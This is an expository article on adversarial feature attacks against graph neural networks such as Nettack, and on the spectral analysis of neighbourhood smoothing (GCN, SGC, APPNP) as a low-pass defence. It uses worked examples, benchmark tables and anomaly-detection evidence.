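# Low-pass filtering and smoothing as a defence against feature attacks on graph neural networks, and when it fails

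## Graph neural networks and attacks on node features

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Each node has a list of numbers that describe it, called its features. In each round of computation, the network replaces a node's numbers with a mixture of its own and those of its neighbours, the nodes it shares an edge with. After two rounds, a node's numbers depend on all the nodes within two edges of it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including fraud detection and drug discovery, and treats GNNs as the default choice for data made up of objects and the relations between them.

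In some of these fields, adversaries such as fraudsters who manipulate online reviews and spammers who plant false information in social networks can edit the features of the nodes they control to make a graph neural network predict wrongly. Averaging weakens a false value at one node by blending it with true values from its neighbours, and a family of defences relies on this effect. But averaging also spreads the false value to those neighbours. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) raised both possibilities in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, noting that a prediction that draws on many nodes may be harder to change, but that a change at one node may cascade to others.

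"Smoothing" here means this averaging over neighbours. Randomised smoothing is a separate technique that adds random noise to the input many times and takes a vote over the outputs.

### Classifying papers by their words and citations

Cora, a standard test graph, consists of 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven topics and has a bag-of-words feature vector with one entry for each of 1,433 vocabulary words. In the simplest version, an entry is 1 if the paper uses the word and 0 otherwise. Other versions store word counts.

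Node classification is the task of predicting the class of every node from the known classes of a few. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their network the topics of 140 Cora papers, 20 per class, and tested it on 1,000 others. Training used the words and citations of all the papers, including the test papers, but the topics of only those 140.

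The data consist of a feature matrix X, with one row per paper and one column per word, and an adjacency matrix A, with one row and one column per paper. The entry of A in row i and column j, written A(i, j), is 1 if a citation links papers i and j, in either direction, and 0 otherwise. Entries of other matrices are written the same way. The degree dᵢ of paper i is the number of its links.

Adding the identity matrix I to A gives every node a link to itself, a self-loop, so that its own features take part in the average. Let D̃ be the diagonal matrix of the new degrees, dᵢ + 1. The smoothing operator is

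Â = D̃^(-1/2)(A + I)D̃^(-1/2)

In the matrix Â, node i's weight on itself is Â(i, i) = 1/(dᵢ + 1), its weight on a neighbour j is Â(i, j) = 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), and all other entries are zero.

When a paper and its three neighbours each have three links, all four weights are 1/4, and ÂX gives the paper the mean of its own word entries and those of its neighbours. If an attacker adds a word to the paper that none of its neighbours use, the paper's entry for that word falls from 1 to 0.25 after one round, and each neighbour's entry rises from 0 to 0.25. When degrees differ, the result is only roughly an average. For example, if one neighbour had 15 links, its weight would be 1/8 and the four weights would sum to 0.875.

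The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling alternates this averaging with an ordinary neural-network layer:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾), starting from H⁽⁰⁾ = X

Here H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the nodes' numbers after l layers, W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Their standard model has two layers:

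Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W⁽⁰⁾) W⁽¹⁾)

The softmax turns each row into probabilities over the classes, and training raises the probability of the right class on the labelled nodes. With two layers, a prediction depends only on nodes up to two links away. Kipf and Welling also tried models with up to ten layers and got their best results with two or three.

### Three models to compare with the GCN

Without Â, the layer rule becomes that of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that classifies each paper from its own words and ignores the citations. Kipf and Welling measured 55.1% accuracy for the MLP and 81.5% for the GCN on Cora. The figures were 46.5% and 70.3% on CiteSeer, another citation graph, and 71.4% and 79.0% on the larger PubMed. The MLP is also a useful control in attack experiments, because editing one paper after training cannot change the MLP's prediction for another.

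The simplified linear GCN keeps the averaging and discards nearly everything else. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, guessed that most of the GCN's benefit came from the local averaging, removed the nonlinearities between layers and merged the weight matrices into one, Θ:

Z = softmax(Âᴷ X Θ)

Simplified graph convolution (SGC) averages each node's features with those of its neighbours K times, then fits a linear classifier to the result. Its accuracy on Cora was 81.0%, compared with 81.4% for a graph convolutional network (GCN). It was one percentage point more accurate than the GCN on CiteSeer and 0.1 points less accurate on PubMed. Because SGC averages with a fixed matrix, one can work out exactly which patterns in the features it keeps and which it shrinks, so much of the theory of smoothing as a low-pass filter starts from this model.

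APPNP, short for approximate personalised propagation of neural predictions, adds a residual connection, a path that brings a node's original values back in after averaging. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, designed it against oversmoothing, the loss of class differences when a network averages too many times. An MLP first turns each node's own features into a preliminary prediction H, and each round of averaging then mixes a fixed share α of H back in:

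Z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α) Â Z⁽ᵏ⁾ + α H, starting from Z⁽⁰⁾ = H

APPNP averages predictions between neighbouring nodes over several rounds, using a rule that Klicpera and colleagues derived from the web-ranking algorithm PageRank. The rounds have no weights to train, and a node never loses its own starting prediction, however many rounds follow. On the citation graph Cora-ML, APPNP averaged 85.1% accuracy over 100 runs, against 83.4% for a carefully tuned GCN. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) counts it as one of the two main ways to combine GNNs with PageRank.

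### What counts as a feature attack

A feature attack changes X, within a budget, to make the network misclassify nodes, and leaves the edges unchanged. On a citation graph, the attacker might add the word "bayesian" to the abstract of a paper on neural networks. An edge attack adds or removes links instead.

An attacker can alter the data after training, when the weights are fixed (a test-time or evasion attack), or before training, so that the network learns its weights from altered data (a poisoning attack). The distinction is less clear on a graph like Cora, because the test papers are already in the graph during training. Zügner and colleagues conclude that test-time attacks are not realistic in this setting, and most of their results come from networks retrained on the altered graph. Test-time attacks are a greater concern for someone who trains a network once and then applies it to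 new data for months.

To make an ordinary classifier with fixed weights misclassify an item, an attacker has to alter that item. In a graph neural network, the attacker can also alter other nodes, because averaging over neighbours can carry the change to the target. An attack is direct if it alters the target node itself and indirect if it alters only other nodes. Zügner and colleagues call the indirect kind an influencer attack, and give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for an account he does not control.

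Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the trained network, including its weights, and can compute how each feature affects each output. In a black-box attack, they see at most the network's outputs. A common approach between the two is a transferred attack, in which they train a substitute network on whatever data are available, compute an attack against it, and apply that attack to the real network.

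The budget limits how much the attacker may change, and its effect depends on how change is measured. For 0/1 features, the usual measure is the number of flipped entries. For continuous features, researchers usually bound a norm of the difference between the old and new features. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. Flipping ten words in one paper is a change of 10 by the count, about 3.2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a small change to every entry of a row but forbids a single flip. Preprocessing complicates the comparison. Kipf and Welling rescale each row of X, and if the entries of a row sum to one afterwards, a word added to a 19-word paper has the value 0.05 instead of 1.

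### Nettack

Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, was the first targeted attack of this kind on GNNs. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one node and tries to change the model's prediction for it. A 2013 forerunner for Markov networks, an older family of models, assumed that the attacker could edit the features of every item. Nettack restricts the changes to a chosen set of nodes, and its budget Δ limits the total number of flipped feature entries and edges.

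Two things make the problem hard. Zeros and ones allow no small steps, so the usual method of following a gradient works poorly, and a poisoning attacker has to anticipate how the network will retrain. Nettack sidesteps the retraining with a substitute model. It drops the nonlinearity from a two-layer GCN, which leaves the scores Â²XW (the same form as the linear GCN with K = 2), and trains W once on the clean data. For a target v with class c₀, the margin of a rival class c is

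(Â²XW)(v, c) − (Â²XW)(v, c₀)

As soon as any rival's margin is positive, the substitute misclassifies the target.

Nettack then makes one flip at a time until its budget is used up. At each step it calculates, for every permitted flip of a feature or an edge, the largest margin that would result. It makes the flip that raises this margin most and updates the graph. The victim network is used only afterwards, when it trains on the altered graph.

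For features the calculation is short, because the margin is linear in X. Adding word i at node u changes the margin of class c by

Â²(v, u) · (W(i, c) − W(i, c₀))

and removing the word changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. The word and the graph contribute separate factors. The difference in W is how much more weight the model gives word i for class c than for class c₀. The entry Â²(v, u) is the share of a change at node u that arrives at v after two rounds of averaging. In the earlier example, if every node nearby has three links, that share is 1/4 for the target itself, 1/8 for a neighbour that has no neighbour in common with the target, and 1/16 for a node two links away along a single path. Smoothing thus discounts every flip by an amount that the attacker can look up in advance. And since the entries of X act independently, an attack on features alone needs no real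 search against this substitute: for a given rival class, the best Δ flips are the ones with the largest positive effects.

Nettack is also designed to keep its changes inconspicuous. It can always remove a word from a paper, but it can add one only if the word fits those already there. To check this, it uses a graph that links words that have occurred together in some paper. The probability of reaching the new word in one random step from a random word of the paper must be above a threshold. Without this rule, the words most often added or removed in neural-network papers included "david", which no paper in that class contained. With the rule, they were words such as "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". When Nettack changes edges, a similar test keeps the degree distribution close to the original.

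Zügner and colleagues tested this attack on 40 target nodes in each of five random splits of the data, with a budget of changes equal to the target's degree plus two. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack and 1% after a direct attack. On CiteSeer, it classified 88% correctly before and 2% after. When the attacker could alter only five randomly chosen neighbours, the GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and 62% on CiteSeer. Direct attacks also did considerable damage when the attacker saw only a tenth of the graph.

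Those numbers come from attacks that flipped both edges and features, so they do not measure the effect of feature attacks alone. On the substitute model, flipping only edges changed the margin more than flipping only features, so a feature-only attack of the same size would probably have done less harm.

### The benchmark graphs

Averaging over neighbours helps a classifier most readily when neighbours tend to belong to the same class. This tendency is homophily, and its opposite is heterophily. The usual measure, which *GCN-SL* (2021) states as a formula, is the edge homophily ratio:

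h = (edges that join two nodes of the same class) / (all edges)

A value near 1 means strong homophily and a value near 0 strong heterophily.

Most experiments on smoothing and robustness use a few small graphs from both ends of this scale. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation graphs. The WebKB graphs (Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell), which *Geom-GCN* (2020) introduced as GNN benchmarks, consist of web pages from university computer science departments, with hyperlinks as edges. The pages fall into five classes: student, project, course, staff and faculty. All six graphs have bag-of-words features.

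| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Homophily h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 0.81 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 0.79 |
| Texas | 183 | 325 | 5 | 1,703 | 0.11 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 512 | 5 | 1,703 | 0.21 |
| Cornell | 183 | 298 | 5 | 1,703 | 0.30 |

The citation graph sizes come from Kipf and Welling, and the WebKB graph sizes come from *Resolving Oversmoothing with Opinion Dissensus* (2025). The homophily values come from *2-hop Neighbor Class Similarity (2NCS)* (2022), except PubMed's, which is from *Preference-driven Knowledge Distillation for Few-shot Node Classification* (2025). That paper uses another version of the WebKB data, in which Cornell has 189 nodes and a homophily of 0.15, half the value in the table. WebKB edge counts also vary between papers.

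Results on the WebKB graphs are weak evidence. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023) argues that the graphs are so small that results vary widely from run to run, and that their classes are badly unbalanced; one class in the Texas graph has a single node. A difference of a few points between two defences on Texas may well be noise.

The name "Cora" is ambiguous. Zügner and colleagues label their Nettack results "Cora", but the experiments used Cora-ML, a separate citation graph with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. Their CiteSeer also differs slightly from the one in the table, because they kept only its largest connected part, which has 2,110 papers.

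## The smoothing step as a low-pass filter

Multiplying X by Â changes each column of X separately. On Cora, a column records which papers use a certain word. If the word belongs to one topic, papers that cite each other mostly have the same value, so the column changes little across edges. An attacker who adds the word to a few unrelated papers creates sharp differences between those papers and their neighbours. Averaging preserves slow variation and shrinks most sharp differences, and the eigenvalues of Â determine exactly how much of each remains.

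### Patterns and their frequencies

The normalised graph Laplacian is the matrix I − Â. For a column x with one number per node, a short calculation gives

xᵀ(I − Â)x = Σ over edges (i, j) of ( xᵢ/√(dᵢ + 1) − xⱼ/√(dⱼ + 1) )²

The right-hand side divides each node's number by √(degree + 1), then adds up the squared differences across edges. The sum is zero when linked nodes have equal rescaled numbers, and it grows as the differences between those numbers grow.

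An eigenvector of I − Â is a column u that the matrix only scales, so that (I − Â)u = λu for some number λ, its eigenvalue. Because I − Â is symmetric, a graph with n nodes has n perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of length 1. Each one assigns a number to every node. The sum of squared differences above, computed for one of these eigenvectors, equals its eigenvalue λ, which is why graph researchers call λ a frequency. With self-loops, all the frequencies are at least 0 and below 2.

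Any column x is a sum of these patterns:

x = c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, with cᵢ = uᵢᵀx

The list of coefficients c₁, …, cₙ is the graph Fourier transform of x. The squares of the coefficients add up to the squared length of x, so we can calculate what share of a perturbation lies at each frequency. *Graph signal processing for machine learning* (Dong, Thanou and colleagues, 2020) traces the name to an analogy with the ordinary Fourier transform, which splits a sound into pure tones.

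### The gain of one round, of L rounds and of APPNP

A graph filter multiplies each coefficient cᵢ by a gain g(λᵢ) that depends only on the frequency. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) describes such a filter as a multiplier on the graph frequencies. A low-pass filter has a gain near 1 at low frequencies and near 0 at high ones.

For one round of averaging the gain follows from the definition. If (I − Â)u = λu, then Âu = (1 − λ)u, so

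g(λ) = 1 − λ for one round, and g(λ) = (1 − λ)ᴸ for L rounds.

A pattern with λ = 0.1 keeps 90% of its size after one round and 81% after two. At λ = 1, a single round removes the pattern. Above 1 the gain is negative, so one round turns positive values negative and negative values positive. This happens because neighbours differ so much at these frequencies that the average takes their sign instead of the node's own. A second round flips the signs back.

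The size of the gain also rises again above λ = 1. After two rounds, patterns at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 both keep a quarter of their size. *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (2019) notes that 1 − λ is low-pass on the interval from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 2. Averaging therefore resembles a low-pass filter only if the graph's highest frequencies stay well below 2.

Self-loops help with this by lowering the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, as Wu and colleagues proved. On Cora it fell from 2 to about 1.5. NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, extended the proof to every eigenvalue above zero, and warned that self-loops with too much weight would push all the frequencies towards zero, so that the filter could no longer separate signal from noise. Self-loops have less effect on graphs with many links per node. *Graphs for deep learning representations*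 (2020) shows that if every node has d links, self-loops multiply each frequency by d/(d + 1), so the highest possible frequency is 2d/(d + 1). This is 1.33 for d = 2 but 1.82 for d = 10. In the worst case at d = 10, where the nodes split into two groups and all links run between the groups, the roughest pattern keeps 67% of its size after two rounds of smoothing.

Balcilar, Renton and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between Spectral and Spatial Domains in Graph Neural Networks*, computed the gain curve of the GCN's averaging step on a ring of 1,001 nodes, on Cora and on CiteSeer. On all three, the gain fell over roughly the first three quarters of the frequency range and then grew in absolute value. It reached zero at a frequency of 1.5 on the ring and about 1.35 on CiteSeer, rather than at 1, because they plotted it against the frequencies of the Laplacian without self-loops. On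 the ring, where every node has degree d = 2, multiplying 1.5 by d/(d + 1) = 2/3 gives 1. When degrees vary, as on Cora, the Laplacians with and without self-loops have different eigenvectors, so the curve plotted against the frequencies without self-loops is only approximate. The gain is exactly 1 − λ on every graph when λ is a frequency of I − Â, the Laplacian with self-loops.

At frequency zero the gain is 1 for any number of rounds. Likewise, *Tackling Over-Smoothing for General Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) states that the largest eigenvalue of Â is exactly 1 and that, on a connected graph, all the others are smaller in absolute value. After very many rounds, the only pattern left has a value proportional to √(dᵢ + 1) at each node i, an effect called oversmoothing.

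APPNP has a different gain, because each of its rounds adds a share α of the starting values back in. Take a component of size c at frequency λ. Every round multiplies the current value by q = (1 − α)(1 − λ) and then adds αc. After L rounds the gain is

qᴸ + α(1 − qᴸ)/(1 − q)

Since q is smaller than 1 in size, qᴸ dies away, and the gain settles at

g(λ) = α / (α + (1 − α)λ)

The same formula follows from the matrix α(I − (1 − α)Â)⁻¹, which Klicpera and colleagues derived for an unlimited number of rounds and used in PPNP, the exact version of APPNP. With α = 0.1 the gain is 1 at λ = 0, 0.25 at λ = 1/3 and 0.1 at λ = 1. It falls steadily over the whole range and never changes sign, so the filter is low-pass in the strict sense. But the gain never reaches zero, and even as λ approaches 2, a pattern keeps about 5% of its size however many rounds follow. The filter works on the MLP's preliminary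 predictions H rather than on the words, so a false word reaches it only as a change in one paper's class scores.

### A ring of six nodes

On a ring of six nodes, each node has two neighbours. With self-loops all the weights are 1/3, so one round replaces each node's number with the mean of its own and its two neighbours' numbers. Â has eigenvalues 1, 2/3 (twice), 0 (twice) and −1/3, so the frequencies are 0, 1/3 (twice), 1 (twice) and 4/3. The table lists one pattern for each frequency, not scaled to length 1, with the gains from the formulas above.

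| Frequency λ | Pattern around the ring | Gain, one round | Gain, two rounds | Gain, APPNP with α = 0.1, many rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4/3 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1/3 | 1/9 | 0.077 |

The frequencies 1/3 and 1 each have a second pattern, perpendicular to the one in the table. Choosing a different perpendicular pair for either frequency would not change the filter's output. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (2026) points this out for repeated eigenvalues in general.

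Suppose an attacker may add a perturbation with ℓ2 norm 1 to one feature column, and the network averages twice.

If the attacker adds 1 to a single node, the first round leaves 1/3 on that node and 1/3 on each neighbour. The second round leaves 1/3 on the node, 2/9 on each neighbour, 1/9 on each of the next two nodes and 0 on the opposite node. The Euclidean length of the perturbation falls from 1 to √19/9, or about 0.48, over the two rounds.

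If the attacker instead adds 0.408 (1/√6) and −0.408 alternately around the ring, the perturbation again has length 1. The first round shrinks each value to 0.136 and flips its sign. The second round flips the signs back and shrinks the values to 0.045, a ninth of their original size.

Finally, the attacker can add 0.408 to every node. The mean of three equal numbers is the same number, so any number of smoothing rounds leaves this perturbation unchanged. Each node still moves by 0.408, more than the 1/3 that remains on the target of the single-node attack of the same length. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives a closed-form attack that exploits this kind of pattern.

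The single-node perturbation falls between the other two because it contains every frequency. One sixth of its squared length lies at frequency 0, one third at 1/3, one third at 1 and one sixth at 4/3. Two rounds multiply these shares by the squared gains:

1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × (4/9)² + 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × (1/9)² = 0.235

The square root of 0.235 is 0.48, which matches the length found by direct averaging. More rounds cannot reduce the length below 0.408, because the part of the perturbation at frequency 0 never shrinks. With repeated smoothing, the perturbation approaches 1/6 on all six nodes. It is therefore only partly right to call a change at one node "high-frequency". On any graph, the average frequency of such a change, weighting each frequency by its share of the squared length, is d/(d + 1) for a node with d links, or 2/3 on the ring.

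Without self-loops, each node in the ring would take the mean of its two neighbours' values, excluding its own, so the alternating perturbation would change sign in every round and never shrink.

### Averaging as a gradient step

One can reach the same operator without any talk of frequencies, by asking for features that differ little between neighbours. The Laplacian smoothing objective measures how far a feature matrix is from that goal:

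½ tr(Xᵀ(I − Â)X)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and the expression is half the sum of squared differences across edges, added up over all columns. Gradient descent reduces such an objective by moving X a small way against its gradient, which is (I − Â)X. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, use the step size 1, and the step becomes

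X − (I − Â)X = ÂX

One round of averaging is one gradient step on the smoothing objective. For a single pattern of size c and frequency λ, the objective is ½λc², which has its minimum at c = 0. A step of size 1 takes c to (1 − λ)c. This stops short of zero if λ is below 1, but if λ is above 1 it overshoots zero and the pattern changes sign.

Many steps bring the objective down to zero, but the features that reach zero depend only on the nodes' degrees and carry no information about class. A residual connection prevents this by adding a second term, which ties the output X to the input X_in:

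α/(2(1 − α)) ‖X − X_in‖² + ½ tr(Xᵀ(I − Â)X)

The first term adds up the squared differences between all entries of X and X_in. A gradient step of size 1 − α on this objective gives (1 − α)ÂX + αX_in, which is APPNP's update. Minimising the objective fully multiplies the component of X_in at graph frequency λ by a gain of α/(α + (1 − α)λ). Increasing α makes the output less smooth and keeps it closer to the input, including any changes an attacker has made.

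Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, put the same result in terms of noise. Suppose that the observed features S are a smooth signal plus noise. To recover the signal, they look for the matrix F that minimises

‖F − S‖² + c · tr(Fᵀ(I − Â)F)

where c > 0 sets how much smoothness counts. They proved that PPNP finds the exact minimum with c = 1/α − 1, so α = 0.1 corresponds to c = 9, and that APPNP approaches this minimum by repeated gradient steps. The GCN's averaging is a single step from the starting point F = S, with step size 1/(2c). At that point the first term has no gradient, so nothing in the step holds the output near the input. A deeper GCN starts a new denoising problem in every layer, with the transformed output of the previous layer as the noisy signal.

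Minimising this objective applies a filter with gain 1/(1 + cλ), a standard low-pass filter in the signal-processing work that Dong and colleagues review. NT and Maehara connect this filter to the GCN through a series expansion. With c = 1, the first two terms around λ = 0 are 1 − λ, which is the gain of one round of GCN averaging. The averaging therefore approximates the exact filter at low frequencies, but the approximation is poor at high frequencies. At λ = 4/3, for example, the exact gain is 0.43 and the GCN's is −0.33.

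### How far the Fourier analogy holds

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian are not a Fourier basis in the classical sense. On a line or an image grid, frequency is tied to shifting the signal, and each wave means the same thing everywhere. A general graph has no such shift. Jiang, Wang and colleagues also object to the usual proof that GCNs are low-pass, which rests on the theorem of Wu and colleagues that self-loops shrink the largest eigenvalue. They point out that shrinking the Laplacian's eigenvalues does not establish how the averaging step scales each pattern.

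The first objection is fair but matters little here, because the gain formulas don't depend on waves or shifts. They need only a symmetric matrix and its eigenvectors, and "frequency" is a name for the sum of squared differences across edges. The second is correct about the theorem alone, but Wu and colleagues also give the gain (1 − λ)ᴷ, which together with the range of λ determines how much each pattern shrinks. Jiang and colleagues themselves agree that GCNs are biased towards low frequencies, but they prefer to derive this directly from the averaging. They compare adding a node's features before and after a round to adding two successive samples in a time series, which is the textbook low-pass filter.

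### NT and Maehara's experiments

The formulas describe what averaging does to any column, but not whether the patterns it keeps are useful. NT and Maehara (2019) claimed that the features of the standard benchmark graphs already contain most of what a classifier needs, that the graph only helps to remove noise from them, and that the averaging in a GCN is only low-pass filtering. They explicitly assumed that the observed features are low-frequency true features plus noise, and that the true features suffice for the task.

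To test the assumption on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, they computed the graph Fourier transform of the features, kept only the k lowest frequencies and rebuilt the features from these. They trained a two-layer MLP on the rebuilt features for 20 epochs, measured its test accuracy and repeated this for increasing k. The MLP had no access to the edges, so the graph could affect it only through the choice of frequencies.

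Accuracy tended to peak when the MLP used at most the lowest 20% of the spectrum. On Cora, adding higher frequencies only reduced accuracy. The pattern was similar on CiteSeer and PubMed, but a graph network gained less over an MLP trained on the original features. NT and Maehara took this as a sign that these two datasets contain less noise to begin with. When they added Gaussian noise to every feature entry, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05, accuracy at the low-frequency end changed relatively little.

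These noise levels are larger than they look because the noise adds up over Cora's 1,433 entries per paper. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a total length of about 1.9. The feature vector of a paper with 19 words has length 4.4 if the entries are 0 or 1, but only 0.23 if they are rescaled to sum to one.

A second experiment compared whole models as the noise in the features rose from 0.01 to 0.05. NT and Maehara included their own model, gfNN (graph filter neural network), which averages the features twice with a fixed operator and then trains a two-layer MLP on the result. As the noise grew, the GCN, the MLP and a logistic regression tended to overfit to it, while gfNN and SGC were comparatively robust. NT and Maehara attribute this robustness to gfNN and SGC finishing their averaging before applying any trained weights. A GCN applies its first trained weights after one round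 of averaging, when much of the noise remains, and can fit those weights to the noise.

In their theory, if random noise is independent and equally strong at every node, L rounds multiply its expected squared length by the average of (1 − λ)²ᴸ over all the graph's frequencies. This average equals the chance that a random walk on the graph, with self-loops, is back at its starting node after 2L steps. On the six-node ring with L = 2, it is 0.235, so random noise keeps 48% of its length, the same as the single-node perturbation. On graphs with few short loops where a typical node has 10 links, two rounds would cut the noise to roughly a tenth of its length. Smoothing also distorts the true features, and this error grows with their highest frequency and the number of rounds. The best number of rounds balances this error against the remaining noise.

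Without added noise, the three graph models scored similarly on the citation graphs, except that SGC scored lower on CiteSeer. NT and Maehara averaged over five random splits of each dataset, which is one reason SGC scores lower here than in Wu and colleagues' tests on the standard split. The last column shows results for an artificial dataset of 4,000 points on two circles, one per class, with an edge from each point to its five nearest neighbours.

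| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Two circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 80.0% | 69.6% | 79.3% | 83.9% |
| SGC | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| gfNN | 80.9% | 69.3% | 81.2% | 84.6% |

The circles example separates the effect of the averaging from that of the trained network. No straight line divides the two circles, so SGC, which has a linear classifier, did little better than guessing. The GCN and gfNN classified most points correctly because they have a nonlinear function between two layers of trained weights. The claim that GCNs "only" filter therefore applies to their averaging step, since the rest of the network can do what an MLP can do.

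Later work has qualified the idea that only low frequencies matter, even on citation graphs. Balcilar and colleagues found in 2020 that a network with a single low-pass filter performed about as well as existing models on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, which supports NT and Maehara. But when they used validation data to choose combinations of filters, the best network for Cora added three mid-frequency filters, and the best for PubMed added a high-pass filter. These networks were more accurate than the earlier models, so the frequencies that averaging suppresses still held some information about the classes.

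NT and Maehara's noise was also random. It affected every node and feature equally and spread its strength evenly over all the frequencies, so most of it was at frequencies that averaging shrinks. Their results show that smoothing removes accidental errors from the features of these graphs, but an attacker who knows the gain curve can put the whole budget at the frequencies where the gain is close to 1.

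## The argument for smoothing as a defence

Liu and colleagues gave the usual argument in their 2021 paper on adaptive residuals. Averaging is a low-pass filter and altered features are likely to be high-frequency, so a node's neighbours help to correct its features. The full argument needs five premises.

| Premise | What would support it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The class signal is low-frequency | A classifier does at least as well on features rebuilt from the lowest frequencies | Links join different classes as often as chance would, or features cancel out within a class |
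| 2. Altered features are mostly high-frequency | Altered nodes differ from their neighbours more than other nodes do | Altered nodes resemble their neighbours |
| 3. The filter therefore removes more of the alteration than of the signal | The alteration shrinks faster than the distance between the classes | The distance between the classes shrinks faster |
| 4. The attacker does not shape the change to the filter | The attacker can edit only a few scattered nodes | An attack computed through the averaging step does as much harm as it would without smoothing |
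| 5. The edges can be trusted | The attacker cannot write to the source of the edges | The attacker can add links, or many links are wrong to begin with |

### How smooth the class signal is

The best evidence for a low-frequency class signal is NT and Maehara's finding that MLPs on the three citation graphs did best with the lowest fifth of the spectrum or less. Homophily explains why. Take a column y that is 1 for the papers of one class and 0 for all others, and subtract its mean. Its average frequency is yᵀ(I − Â)y / yᵀy. If every node has d links and the C classes are equally large, this averages over the classes to

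d/(d + 1) × (1 − h) × C/(C − 1)

A change at a single node has an average frequency of d/(d + 1), so the class pattern is smoother than a one-node change whenever h is above 1/C, which is roughly the homophily of a graph with random links. With Cora's values (about four links per paper, seven classes, h = 0.81), the average frequency is 0.18 for the class pattern and 0.80 for a one-node change. With the values for Texas (five classes, h = 0.11), the figures are 0.87 and 0.78, so averaging would shrink the class pattern more than the change. Real graphs have unequal classes and degrees, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

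Fraudsters can also make the class signal rougher on purpose. *Addressing Graph Anomaly Detection via Causal Edge Separation and Spectrum* (2025) applies a ratio of the same form to the labels "anomalous" and "normal". The ratio rises as fraudsters hide their links to one another and add links to normal nodes.

Linked nodes can share a class without having similar features. *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2022) studies artificial data in which each class consists of two equal-sized clusters with opposite feature means, μ and −μ for one class and ν and −ν for the other. Links depend only on class, so in either class a node's neighbours come from both clusters and their features average to about zero. One round of averaging on the raw features therefore makes the two classes nearly indistinguishable, even if most links stay within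 a class.

Averaging helped on these data when it came in the second or third layer, after trained weights had made the classes linearly separable. It then reduced the distance between class means required for perfect classification by a factor of at least the fourth root of the average degree. How the averaging steps were placed within those later layers made little difference. APPNP therefore suits such data better than a GCN, because it applies its MLP before any averaging.

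### How rough an alteration is

Evidence about which graph frequencies altered features occupy comes largely from graph anomaly detection, the task of finding fraudulent or fake nodes. Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection*, found that anomalies shift the energy of a feature column (its squared length) towards higher frequencies, which they called the "right-shift". They proved this for features drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With the unnormalised Laplacian, the mean contributes energy only at frequency zero, while random variation around the mean contributes at every frequency, so the low-frequency share of the energy falls as σ/|μ| grows.

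They then tested the effect on four real graphs, of Amazon users, Yelp reviews, financial transactions and a social network. Removing the anomalous nodes lowered the average frequency of the features by 0.59%, 1.61%, 0.34% and 5.36% respectively. Removing the same number of random nodes changed it by at most 0.15%. The decreases support the premise but are small, partly because anomalies made up only 3% to 15% of the nodes.

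Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Spectral Energy Shifts in Spatio-Temporal Graph Anomaly Detection*, found the opposite for camouflaged anomalies, which imitate normal nodes. Their example is paid reviewers who all give high ratings, which makes the ratings more uniform. In an artificial graph of 1,000 nodes, they replaced the features of up to half the nodes with the average of their neighbours' features, and the energy moved to lower frequencies. On the Yelp graph, fake reviews had lower energy than genuine ones in 26 of 32 features according to one passage of the paper, and in half of them according to another.

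The two Yelp results are compatible because Tang and colleagues compared the whole graph with and without its fake reviews, while the 2026 paper compared the neighbourhoods of fake and genuine reviews.

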